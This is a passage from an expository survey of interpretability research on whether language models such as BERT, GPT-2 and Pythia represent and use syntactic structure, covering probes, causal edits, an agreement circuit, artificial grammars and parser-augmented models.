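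A probe for each word's depth in the tree also recovered syntax well, but edits made with it had no consistent effect on BERT. Edits made with the distance probe had no consistent effect on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. One test sentence for that model was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", followed by the question "Who was desperate?" The model's answer depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which tree they chose.

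Even the positive result may not show that BERT uses syntax, because the edit changes every hidden state, including the one at the blank. A probe trained on ordinary text may have learned that a plural verb tends to go with one tree and a singular verb with the other. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes do depend somewhat on number agreement. The edit could then add plural information directly to the hidden state at the blank, and BERT would predict "were" without using the rest of the tree. Repeating the experiment without editing that hidden state would test this.

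### Dropout probes and redundant copies

When an edit has no effect, the model may not use the property, or the edit may have missed the part that the model uses. Suppose a hidden state stores the subject's grammatical number twice, as (1, 1) for plural and (−1, −1) for singular. A probe can classify the subject perfectly using only the second value. Using this probe to edit a plural subject changes (1, 1) to (1, −1), which the probe classifies as singular. If BERT's later layers use only the first value, BERT will still predict a plural verb, even though it relies on grammatical number.

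Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that BERT stores syntax redundantly. They split its 768 dimensions in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the tree. The first half had 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the second half had 2.6, and all 768 together had only 2.7. Most of the information in one half is therefore also in the other.

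Their remedy is the dropout probe, which loses a random part of its input at each step of training. Because any one copy of the syntactic information may be missing, the probe learns to use all of them, and edits made with it change every copy. With dropout, edits made using the depth probe also affected BERT's predictions. Edits to a question-answering BERT changed its predictions too, most clearly for sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall". Dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting trees, so better parsing can't explain the larger effects. But part of the change from the earlier study came from training the probes for longer, since the distance probe now had a small effect on the question-answering model even without dropout.

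The researchers also gave the question-answering model 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" It answered more accurately when they pushed the hidden states in layer 4 towards the correct tree. This is stronger evidence that the model uses syntax than a change in output alone, because an edit that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to improve its answers.

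For two versions of BERT trained on natural language inference, edits made with any of the probes shifted predictions by at most 1 percentage point on sentences where the answer depended on the tree. Tucker and colleagues take this as a sign that these models may not use syntax. But both models predicted that the second sentence followed from the first for every prompt, so they may have been too strongly biased towards that answer for an edit to have a visible effect. One of them was also 99% accurate on a separate test with pairs like "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", so supplying the correct tree could hardly have helped there.

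### Partial trees and grammatical number

BERT sees the whole sentence, whereas a next-word model has to work with an unfinished tree. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022), Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes on GPT-2 to predict the steps of a parser that builds the tree from left to right. Given the hidden states of two words, h₁ and h₂, such a probe assigns a probability to each possible step *a*:

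P(a) ∝ exp(eₐ · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + bₐ)

Here MLP is a small neural network, and eₐ and bₐ are learned separately for each step. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which applies the same probes to the small model Pythia-70M, describes the three steps. LEFT-ARC makes the earlier of two words or subtrees depend on the later one, RIGHT-ARC does the opposite, and GEN adds the next word without drawing a link. For "The dogs bark", the parser adds "The" and "dogs", makes "The" depend on "dogs", adds "bark", and makes "dogs" depend on it. Eisape and colleagues found that editing GPT-2's hidden states towards a different partial tree could steer how it continued an ambiguous sentence.

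*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied grammatical number, which a model needs for subject–verb agreement. Erasing number from BERT's hidden states made its agreement worse, which shows that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number. BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, and erasing it at different layers showed where the information passes from the subject to the verb.

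### The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B

A circuit is a set of a model's parts that together produce some behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuit for agreement down to single neurons, the units of a transformer's feedforward networks. The study used Pythia-1B, a next-word model with one billion parameters, and ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model. Copies of these models are available from many points in training, so the researchers could follow the circuit as it developed.

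Their test sentences come in pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "is" and "are". The agreement gap *G* measures how strongly the model prefers the verb that fits the first sentence:

G = average of log( p(is) / p(are) )

It should be positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. The researchers then tested parts of the model in two ways while it processed the first sentence. To measure necessity, they replaced a part's activity with its average over many sentences, which removes any information about this particular subject. To measure sufficiency, they replaced it with the part's activity from the second sentence:

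necessity = (G₁ − G_averaged) / G₁

sufficiency = (G₁ − G_swapped) / (G₁ − G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the normal gaps for the first and second sentences. For the final circuit in Pythia-1B, G₁ was 3.48 and G₂ was −3.48. Averaging the circuit's activity reduced the gap to 0.76, so its necessity was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping in the activity from the other sentence changed the gap to −2.29, for a sufficiency of 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Changing this circuit alone therefore had most of the effect of changing the subject itself.

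### A mechanism that changes while behaviour stays the same

The models learned agreement very early. After 512 of 143,000 training steps, they always preferred singular verbs, whatever the subject. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B got 99% of the pairs right, and the ten smaller models had a median of 97%. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to 95% for Pythia-1B and a median of 92% for the smaller models. Pythia-1B's remaining errors were all in sentences with an attractor of the opposite number.

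The circuit kept changing long after that. The table shows how many neurons at the subject's position are needed to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. For three attention heads, it gives the lower of the two scores. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 (%) | Layer 15, head 2 (%) | Layer 13, head 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
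| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

Most of the shrinking had happened by step 18,000, but the computation kept moving from layer 15 to layer 13. Of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000, 18 were still there at the end, but they fed a different attention head.

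In eight of the ten smaller models, the number of neurons fell from several hundred to between 6 and 58. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, and their circuits grew again afterwards. In one of them, the number rose from 35 to 255, and only one of the original 35 neurons remained. This model also lost much of its ability to handle agreement and then relearned it. The leading attention head changed in six of the ten models. Yao and colleagues don't know why the circuits shrink or shift to other components. Except in the model that relearned agreement, accuracy changed little after step 2,000, so a test of behaviour would have missed these changes. Different copies of a model may also use different circuits.

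### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

For the final version of Pythia-1B, the researchers reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and head 7 of layer 13. Ten of the neurons are at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12. They respond strongly to plural nouns and barely respond to singular nouns or words that aren't nouns. The attention head carries this signal to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb form. Three of these favour the correct form and five work against it. Averaging out the activity of those five widened the agreement gap by 25%.

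A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. The whole circuit does nearly as well as the full set of neurons in the same layers and positions, which is about 6,000 times as large and reaches 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency.

The circuit is incomplete. Yao and colleagues chose some of its parts by hand and left out the lowest layer, which may be where the model first computes a noun's number. Head 2 of layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

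It generalises well beyond the sentences used to find it. Sufficiency was 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, 82% with new subjects, 85% with new verbs, and between 80% and 89% when a relative clause came between subject and verb. It dropped to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model's preference for the correct verb was just as strong in these sentences, so much of it must come from other parts of the model. The researchers suspect the neurons that determine the verb form work properly only right after a noun.

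### Mechanisms shared between constructions

We would expect a model with a general grasp of syntax to use some of the same parts for different constructions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) tests this on filler–gap dependencies, in which a word like "who" (the filler) stands for a phrase missing later in the sentence (the gap). "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object. Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching, as Chen and Chin did in their study of phases, but measured its effect on the next word instead of on distances between hidden states.

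They compared seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, stood out in all seven. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a mechanism shared across constructions. Sentences like "Paris is the capital of", which require the model to retrieve a fact from a word about equally far back, showed a different pattern, so the three heads are not just a general means of carrying information over that distance.

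The results were different for words such as "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation, a question or a conditional. The parts that mattered varied across eight constructions of this kind. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because these words depend on meaning as well as structure.

To check whether the three heads matter outside their own test sentences, the researchers multiplied the heads' output by up to 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler–gap sentences rose in most sets where there was room for improvement, including sets where the missing phrase was a subject instead of an object. It also rose for several other phenomena, including subject–verb agreement, where all of the improvement came from sentences with an attractor. One of the three heads, head 6 of layer 7, also appears to rank among the top three for agreement in Yao and colleagues' study of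 the same model, although its score there is only 6.4%. It may help identify the subject before head 7 of layer 13 passes on the subject's number, but nobody has tested this.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which direction in the hidden states controls an output. If *b* is the hidden state from one sentence, *s* the corresponding one from another, and *a* the learned direction (with length 1), the edited state is

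b + ((s − b) · a) a

This changes *b* only along *a*. The directions worked on sentences similar to the training examples but largely failed with new vocabulary and new sentence templates. Activation patching gave consistent results on both. Yao and colleagues used DAS to find their single direction and tested it on new sentences built from the same template and nouns, so their evidence for it is narrower than their evidence for the whole circuit.

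### Mechanisms shared between languages

Chi and colleagues found that a structural probe trained on some languages also recovers trees in others. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, asked whether models also use the same directions across languages to produce their output. For instance, they used DAS to learn a direction that switches an English verb between "is" and "are", then edited hidden states for Italian sentences along that direction and checked whether the model switched between "è" and "sono". They tested agreement, pronoun gender and filler–gap dependencies in four models and 15 languages, although not every language has all three.

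For all three constructions, the directions worked across languages far better than in the controls, which used unrelated output words or a different construction. DAS's tendency to overfit can't easily explain this, since a direction that depended on particular English words wouldn't work in Bulgarian. A direction could still transfer because it represents a shared meaning, such as "more than one", and not a grammatical category. The researchers argue that the directions don't only match words with their translations, because the effects persisted with new output words. That result doesn't rule out shared meaning, since a direction representing "more than one" would also work with new words.

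Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. It is unclear how much of this is due to grammar, because such languages also tend to have more related words and shared tokens. In the one model whose training data were public, the languages that transferred well to others also tended to receive transfer well. Most of these languages had grammar close to that of the others in the sample, and they were not consistently the ones with the most training data. Boguraev and colleagues treat these correlations as suggestive because they had only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

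### Does agreement require a tree?

The circuit in Pythia-1B is good evidence that the model uses grammatical number, but much weaker evidence that it uses a tree, because the circuit only passes on a plural signal and nothing in it represents a tree. The model needs syntax only to pick the right noun. In "The guard near the doctors", the attention head has to convey the number of "guard" rather than "doctors", and Yao and colleagues did not analyse how it does so.

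One of their tests rules out the simplest rule, copying the number of the first noun. They added phrases such as "In the park" before the subject, so that the first noun was always singular. The model still strongly preferred plural verbs after plural subjects, and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%. But copying the number of the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition gives the right verb in all their templates. This rule requires recognising prepositions and the nouns that go with them, but not building a tree of the whole sentence.

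A sentence like "The guard that the doctors like is tall" would separate the two explanations. Under the rule, "guard" is the subject of both verbs, while in a parse tree "doctors" is the subject of "like" and "guard" is the subject of "is". Yao and colleagues' relative clauses contained only past-tense verbs such as "liked", which have the same form for singular and plural, so getting the verb form right never required finding the inner subject.

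Coordinated subjects pose another problem for a rule that copies the number of a single noun. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog were falling", the verb is plural because "the boy and the dog" is one phrase, although each noun is singular. So the 2021 experiment by Tucker and colleagues is better evidence for tree-like structure than the agreement circuit is, if the effect remains when the blank is left unedited.

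A narrow circuit doesn't rule out a parse tree either. The model could work out the structure in its lower layers and use head 7 of layer 13 only for the last step, carrying the subject's number to the verb. If so, changing one link in the tree should change everything that depends on it. Making "doctors" the subject, for example, should affect both the verb's number and the model's answer to a question about who is tall. Kumon and Yanaka's study comes closest to testing this, since boosting heads affected several constructions at once. But multiplying a head's output strengthens everything it carries and doesn't change any particular link.

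## Models trained on artificial grammars

On natural text, a probe's errors may come from the treebank's annotations, and it may find the right tree by relying on the words' meanings. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing a grammar, generating text from it and training a new model on that text. They then know the tree behind every sentence, and the probe can't infer that tree from what the words mean.

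Most of these experiments use a probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of rules that replace a symbol with other symbols or with a word, each with a fixed probability. This one generates verb phrases:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| VP → V NP | 0.8 |
| VP → VP PP | 0.2 |
| NP → NP PP | 0.3 |
| NP → dogs | 0.4 |
| NP → cats | 0.3 |
| PP → P NP | 1 |
| V → saw | 1 |
| P → near | 1 |

The grammar can produce "saw dogs near cats" in two ways. Either "dogs near cats" is a noun phrase, or "near cats" describes where the seeing took place.

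### The inside-outside algorithm

The inside-outside algorithm computes how probable each phrase is across all possible trees, without listing the trees one by one. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that symbol A produces exactly the words from *i* to *j*. For a single word, it is the probability of the rule. For longer stretches, the algorithm adds up all the rules and all the places *k* where the stretch could split:

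α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k + 1, j)

It works from short stretches to long ones:

- "near cats" as a PP: 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3
- "saw dogs" as a VP: 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.32
- "dogs near cats" as an NP: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036
- "saw dogs near cats" as a VP: 0.8 × 1 × 0.036 + 0.2 × 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.048

The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability that the grammar produces everything around the stretch, with A filling the gap. For "dogs near cats" as a noun phrase, it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Multiplying this by the inside probability and dividing by the probability of the whole sentence gives 0.8 × 0.036 / 0.048 = 0.6, so "dogs near cats" has a 60% probability of being a phrase. The same calculation gives 40% for "saw dogs".

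Outside probabilities can also be used to predict a masked word. The probability of word *w* at position *i* is proportional to Σ β(A, i, i) · P(A → w), summed over all symbols A. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi et al., 2023) proves that no other method predicts masked words better on text from such a grammar. BERT's training task therefore rewards a model for computing these probabilities, although other computations could give the same predictions.

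### Fitting the algorithm into a transformer

Zhao and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out the algorithm by describing one that does. Its first layers compute the inside probabilities, starting with the shortest stretches, and its later layers compute the outside probabilities, starting with the longest. To process "dogs near cats", an attention head at "dogs" attends only to "cats". The vector at "dogs" already contains the inside probabilities of stretches that begin there, and the vector at "cats" contains those of stretches that end there. Multiplying the matching pairs, weighted by the rule probabilities, covers every possible split.

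The exact version needs at least one attention head per symbol, and the English grammar that the researchers took from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 symbols. They shrank it by keeping only the 20 most common phrase symbols and 45 word-level ones, then compressing symbols whose probabilities tend to rise and fall together. For a sentence of 25 words, the sizes are:

| | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Numbers per hidden state |
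|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | about 50 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Approximate algorithm | 51 | 15 | 1,275 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 768 |

The approximation lowers F1 on newspaper sentences from 78.8% to 71.3%, which is still far above the 40% or less that right-branching trees score. Zhao and colleagues call the model moderate in size, but only its width is moderate. The number of layers grows with sentence length, so 12 layers would be enough for only five words. The construction also replaces the usual softmax in attention with a simpler function. The proof doesn't show that BERT can parse longer sentences, but it doesn't rule that out, because another construction might need fewer layers.

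### Probabilities over many trees

Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on text generated from the English grammar. A linear probe recovered constituency trees from the 12-layer model with an F1 of 71.3%, compared with less than 41% from the vectors before the first layer. The right benchmark for the 71.3% is 81.6%, the score of the inside-outside algorithm with full knowledge of the grammar. Even a perfect parser scores below 100% on such text, because the grammar sometimes generates a sentence from a less probable tree.

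A second probe predicted the probability that a stretch of words formed a phrase, using the last-layer hidden states of the stretch's first and last words. On real newspaper sentences, a small neural network's predictions correlated with the algorithm's values at 0.93 for two-word stretches and 0.77 for ten-word ones. For a linear probe, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.51. The evidence for long phrases therefore depends on the more powerful probe, which was also better than the linear probe at learning arbitrary labels in control tasks for the tree probes.

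The models hold information that resembles the algorithm's results, but they probably don't follow the construction in the proof. A model with three layers had an F1 of 70.0%, almost as high as the 12-layer model's, and three layers are far too few to work through a sentence one span length at a time.

If a model holds probabilities over several trees, a probe for a single tree will underestimate what the model knows about syntax. Suppose a model correctly gives "dogs near cats" a 60% chance of being a phrase. A probe that reads off the likelier tree will be wrong 40% of the time, even though the model's probabilities are correct. A structural probe might do worse, because it assigns one distance to each pair of words. "Cats" is one link from "dogs" and two from "saw" in one tree, and two from "dogs" and one from "saw" in the other. Hidden states that averaged the two trees would put "cats"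 1.4 from "dogs" and 1.6 from "saw", which fits neither tree.

This can explain only some of the errors that probes make on natural text. "The keys to the cabinet are big" has only one sensible tree, but the polar probe still tended to get such sentences wrong.

### Long strings and deep trees

English is an easy test in some ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, whose sentences are short and rarely ambiguous for long. They therefore designed harder grammars with seven levels, most with three symbols per level. These typically generate strings of 200 to 350 tokens that look like "3322131…". The same few tokens can belong to many different phrases, so a parser has to consider the whole string.

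They trained models the size of the small GPT-2 on these strings, then trained linear probes to predict, for each token, which symbol lies above it at each level of the tree. The probe could combine hidden states from different positions, with weights that depended only on the positions. The table shows its accuracy for the hardest grammar:

| Level of the tree | GPT-2, relative positions (%) | GPT-2, fixed attention (%) | DeBERTa (%) | Untrained GPT-2 (%) |
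|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the tokens) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa, a successor of BERT that fills in masked tokens, did worse on the top levels. Allen-Zhu and Li say this is because a model can usually fill a blank by matching patterns in the 20 or so tokens around it, whereas generating a valid string requires keeping track of the whole tree. In the GPT-2 models, the information about a phrase is concentrated at or next to its last token, where a next-word model first has enough input to detect that the phrase is complete.

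The attention weights are consistent with this. Allen-Zhu and Li first subtracted the average attention for each distance, since the models mostly attend to nearby tokens anyway. The remaining attention was strongest between the last tokens of neighbouring phrases. A parser that builds large phrases from small ones needs this link because, to combine two neighbouring phrases at the end of the second, it has to look up what it found at the end of the first. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models largely mimic such a parser, though they can't say which of its many possible versions.

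Their own results weaken this argument. In the "fixed attention" column, each attention head averages a set number of preceding tokens, whatever they are, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases. Yet the probe recovers the tree just as well. The model with relative positions matches the grammar's probabilities more closely, so flexible attention helps with prediction. But a high probe score doesn't require it. Changing the attention between phrase ends and checking the effect on next-token predictions would be a more direct test.

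These results also leave open how a model could discover the rules. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, propose a mechanism for networks trained to name the symbol at the top of the tree. Pairs or triples of neighbouring tokens that come from the same symbol are related to the top symbol in the same way, so a learner can group them, treat each group as a new symbol, and repeat the process one level up. Their theory predicts how the number of training examples needed grows with the number of rules and the vocabulary size, and the networks they trained matched the prediction. However, these networks learned from labelled strings, which language models do not have.

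### Two rules that fit the same examples

Artificial data can also show which of two rules a model learns when its training examples fit both. To turn "The dogs do chase the cats that don't sleep" into a question, a speaker moves "do" to the front. The speaker could be following a hierarchical rule (move the main verb's auxiliary) or a linear one (move the first auxiliary). But for "The dogs that don't bark do sleep", the hierarchical rule gives "Do the dogs that don't bark sleep?" and the linear rule gives "Don't the dogs that bark do sleep?" Chomsky argued that children must have an innate preference for the hierarchical rule, because they learn it even though they rarely hear sentences that would decide between the two.

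McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks only on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on questions that don't. The training data also included sentences of the second kind, but only to be copied unchanged. In a second task, the networks had to put verbs into the present tense, where the verb could agree with its subject or with the most recent noun. The table shows how often the networks followed the hierarchical rule, as medians over 100 training runs:

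| Network | Questions (%) | Tense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 1 | 4 |
| Recurrent network, text with brackets around phrases | 35 | 0 |
| Tree-shaped network, right-branching trees | 5 | 7 |
| Tree-shaped network, correct trees | 99 | 94 |

Some other recurrent networks tended to follow the hierarchical rule for questions, but none did for tense. Only a network whose computation followed the correct parse tree tended to follow the rule in both tasks. The tree didn't force this result, since the same network learned the linear rule perfectly from examples that required it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do may require building syntactic structure into the network.

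### The effect of the training objective

That conclusion depended on what the networks were trained to predict. McCoy and colleagues had trained theirs to produce only the output, such as the question. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives for small transformers on five tasks, including forming English and German questions. Only language modelling, which requires the model to predict every word of both the original sentence and the question, led to hierarchical generalisation on all five tasks. It also led a recurrent network to generalise hierarchically on English questions, so neither explicit trees nor a transformer is necessary for this kind of generalisation.

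The preference isn't fully reliable. The language models averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense over five training runs, and some runs reached 100%. They also handled familiar kinds of sentence perfectly long before they generalised to the new kind.

During this delay, a model can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a model that followed the hierarchical rule only 30% of the time and searched for attention heads to switch off. One set of remaining heads followed that rule 100% of the time, and another 0%. The same search failed on untrained networks, so the search alone didn't create the rules. Both sets remained for most of training, even as the model's behaviour became more hierarchical. When the training data included 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the researchers could no longer find a set of heads that followed the linear rule.

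To explain the preference, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars by how well they balance simplicity and fit:

log P(grammar | data) = log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar) + constant

Each grammar's score adds log P(grammar), which is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, to a log probability that measures how well the grammar fits the sentences. For 120 types of sentence, a hierarchical grammar scored −367 − 639 = −1,006 and a linear one scored −619 − 616 = −1,235. The linear grammar fits slightly better but needs many more rules. Transformers trained on these sentences generalised hierarchically. With only 12 types of sentence, a grammar that lets any word follow any other had the best score, and the transformers showed no preference for either the hierarchical or the linear rule.

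This agreement between theory and behaviour rests on two datasets, and only the larger one contains relative clauses. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that such clauses matter a great deal when they come between a subject and its verb. In their experiments on questions, none of the 50 models that copied no sentences of this kind learned the hierarchical rule, while most of those that copied only such sentences did. When the sentences to copy were mixed, models that differed only in their random starting point either followed one rule or the other completely or kept switching between them. An average of 75% may therefore not describe any individual model well.

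### Combining transformations

*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also transforms sentences, but uses ordinary English that another language model generated. The ten transformations include passives, questions, and changes such as "It seems that John is honest" to "John seems to be honest".

They first measured how far apart a sentence and its transformed version are in the last layer of Pythia-410M at different points in training. The average distance grew throughout and rose sharply around step 64,000, which they interpret as a sudden emergence of structure. The distance would also grow if all hidden-state vectors grew in length, so the measure needs a comparison with sentence pairs that differ in other ways. Models in the same family learn subject–verb agreement by about step 2,000, so the jump can't mark the beginning of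 syntax in general. They also link the jump to reasoning ability in one place and to word prediction in another.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to apply transformations named only by letters. The model got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right. When given the intermediate sentence, it got 82.7% right for pairs of transformations it had seen together in training, but only 4.9% for new pairs. The researchers conclude that the model can't flexibly recombine what it has learned, at least from so little data. But the test depends on combining newly learned labels as much as on syntax, so a model could fail it and still turn an active sentence into a passive question when asked in plain English.

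### What carries over to natural text

Experiments on artificial grammars are best at showing what is possible. Those on questions and tense show that a network can come to prefer a hierarchical rule without training on parse trees, which removes one reason to doubt that models trained on natural text could do the same. They don't show that such models did. Natural text contains at least some sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule, and a model trained on enough of them can learn the rule without a prior preference for it. Only researchers who control the whole training set can tell whether a model had that preference or learned the rule from such sentences.

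Sentences in natural text are also shorter and less ambiguous than Allen-Zhu and Li's strings, so a model has less need to parse them thoroughly and can often rely on meaning instead. BERT-like models fell behind on the upper levels of the artificial trees, but on natural text, probes recover better dependency trees from BERT-large than from the much larger Llama 2. This reversal may partly reflect the probes, since Allen-Zhu and Li's could combine information from the whole string while a structural probe compares two words at a time. Running their kind of probe on models trained on English would show how much of the reversal is due to the probe rather than the language.

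## Adding parser trees to pretrained models

A full parser built on multilingual BERT produces far better trees than a probe on the same model, so a pretrained model might gain something from a parser tree. Researchers have trained models to parse before training them on a task, added networks that follow the links of a tree, used trees to guide attention, and written trees into prompts. All of these except the prompts also give the model more training or more parameters, so the fairest comparison is with a model that gets the same additional training or parameters without the tree.

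### Learning to parse before the task

Glavaš and Vulić put a very simple parser on top of BERT, RoBERTa and two multilingual models. It scores how likely word *i* is to depend on word *j* as

score(i, j) = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ + bias

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the words' hidden states in the last layer and W is a trained matrix. Each word attaches to the word with the highest score. Parsers of this type usually have further layers between the hidden states and the scores. Glavaš and Vulić left them out so that the transformer itself would have to learn the syntax. It did: after training on an English treebank, RoBERTa had a UAS of 93.0%.

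They then trained each model on a language-understanding task. Learning to parse might overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining, so they also tried a version that froze the original weights during this step and trained only small added modules called adapters. The English results, in percent correct, were:

| Model | Parsing step | Paraphrases | Social reasoning | Inference | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
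| BERT | None | 92.4 | 60.7 | 84.1 | 53.3 |
| BERT | All weights | 91.9 | 58.8 | 84.4 | 56.7 |
| BERT | Adapters only | 92.4 | 58.3 | 84.1 | 53.3 |
| RoBERTa | None | 94.7 | 67.2 | 88.4 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa | All weights | 94.9 | 66.5 | 87.7 | 64.5 |
| RoBERTa | Adapters only | 94.7 | 67.3 | 87.9 | 66.3 |

HANS tests inference on pairs of sentences whose shared words are misleading. For example, "The dogs near the cats bark" contains the words "the cats bark" but doesn't imply that the cats bark. Syntax should matter most on this test, and BERT did gain 3.4 points after training on parsing. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa had already learned this syntax from its larger pretraining corpus. That could explain why RoBERTa didn't gain, but not why it lost 2.9 points. If training on parsing can lower the score by that much, a 3.4-point gain is weak evidence that syntax helped.

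In a second experiment, the multilingual models were trained to parse German, French, Turkish or Chinese, then trained on a task in English and tested on it in the language they had learned to parse. When all weights were trained, the parsing step improved XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on only one of nine tests. Multilingual BERT gained 3.4 points on Chinese paraphrases, 4.2 on Chinese causal reasoning and 5.4 on Turkish causal reasoning. Its Turkish score without the parsing step was 52.0%, and the adapter version scored 50.4%, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

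To find out whether the trees were responsible, Glavaš and Vulić replaced the parsing step with ordinary masked-word training on the same sentences. They did this for four cases in which multilingual BERT had improved:

| Test | No extra step (%) | Parsing (%) | Masked words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, French | 86.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Paraphrases, Chinese | 76.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Causal reasoning, Turkish | 52.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
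| Causal reasoning, Chinese | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.2 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from training on more text in the language. The exception was Chinese causal reasoning, where the trees accounted for about half of the benefit.

### Trees from annotators and trees from parsers

A model that has learned to parse may not use that skill in a later task. Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, instead supplied a tree with every sentence. They used a graph network, which works like a transformer except that each word attends only to its neighbours in the tree:

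αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the usual product of query and key, and the sum covers only the words linked to word *i*. In "The dogs near the cat bark", "dogs" can attend to "The", "cat" and "bark". Information from "near" reaches "dogs" one layer later, through "cat".

In "late fusion", the graph network processes BERT's final hidden states, and a gate decides how much of the result to use. In "joint fusion", the graph network runs first, and every attention layer of BERT adds its output to the keys and values. The main task was semantic role labelling on newspaper text. The researchers compared trees from human annotators with those from two parsers, one trained on web text and the other on the same newspaper corpus:

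| Trees at test time | UAS of the trees (%) | Late fusion, F1 (%) | Joint fusion, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT-base) | – | 87.48 | 87.48 |
| Parser trained on web text | 84.20 | 87.45 | 87.36 |
| Parser trained on the same corpus | 92.66 | 87.39 | 87.52 |
| Annotators | 100 | 90.12 | 90.97 |

Human-annotated trees raised F1 by up to 3.5 points, but the gain vanished when the trees came from a parser that attached 93% of words correctly. The same happened on a second dataset. Sachan and colleagues present this as a warning, because researchers often develop such systems with human-annotated trees and expect them to work as well with a good parser.

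The result for the better parser may understate how much its trees can help. That system was trained on the annotators' trees and saw parser trees only at test time, so it couldn't learn when to discount them. Sachan and colleagues' analysis suggests that this matters. They gave the system trained on annotators' trees the weaker parser's trees instead and measured how much F1 it lost on each sentence. The loss shrank by about 0.35 points for each additional point of UAS. For a system trained on the weaker parser's trees, it shrank by only 0.08 points, so that system apparently relied on the trees less. They didn't train a system on the better parser's trees, which would have been the fairest test of whether a parser can help.

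The annotators' trees may also contain information about meaning. In Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas," an annotator has to decide who is wearing the pajamas to attach "in my pajamas," and that decision also helps determine the phrase's semantic role. A parser has to predict the attachment and can get it wrong.

Trees helped little on the other two tasks. In named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and so on), even the annotators' trees lowered F1 slightly, from 89.2% to 89.0%. In relation extraction, which identifies how two named entities are related, only parser trees were available. Late fusion raised F1 from 77.1% to 77.4%, but joint fusion lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because the sentences were longer.

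### Masks that limit attention

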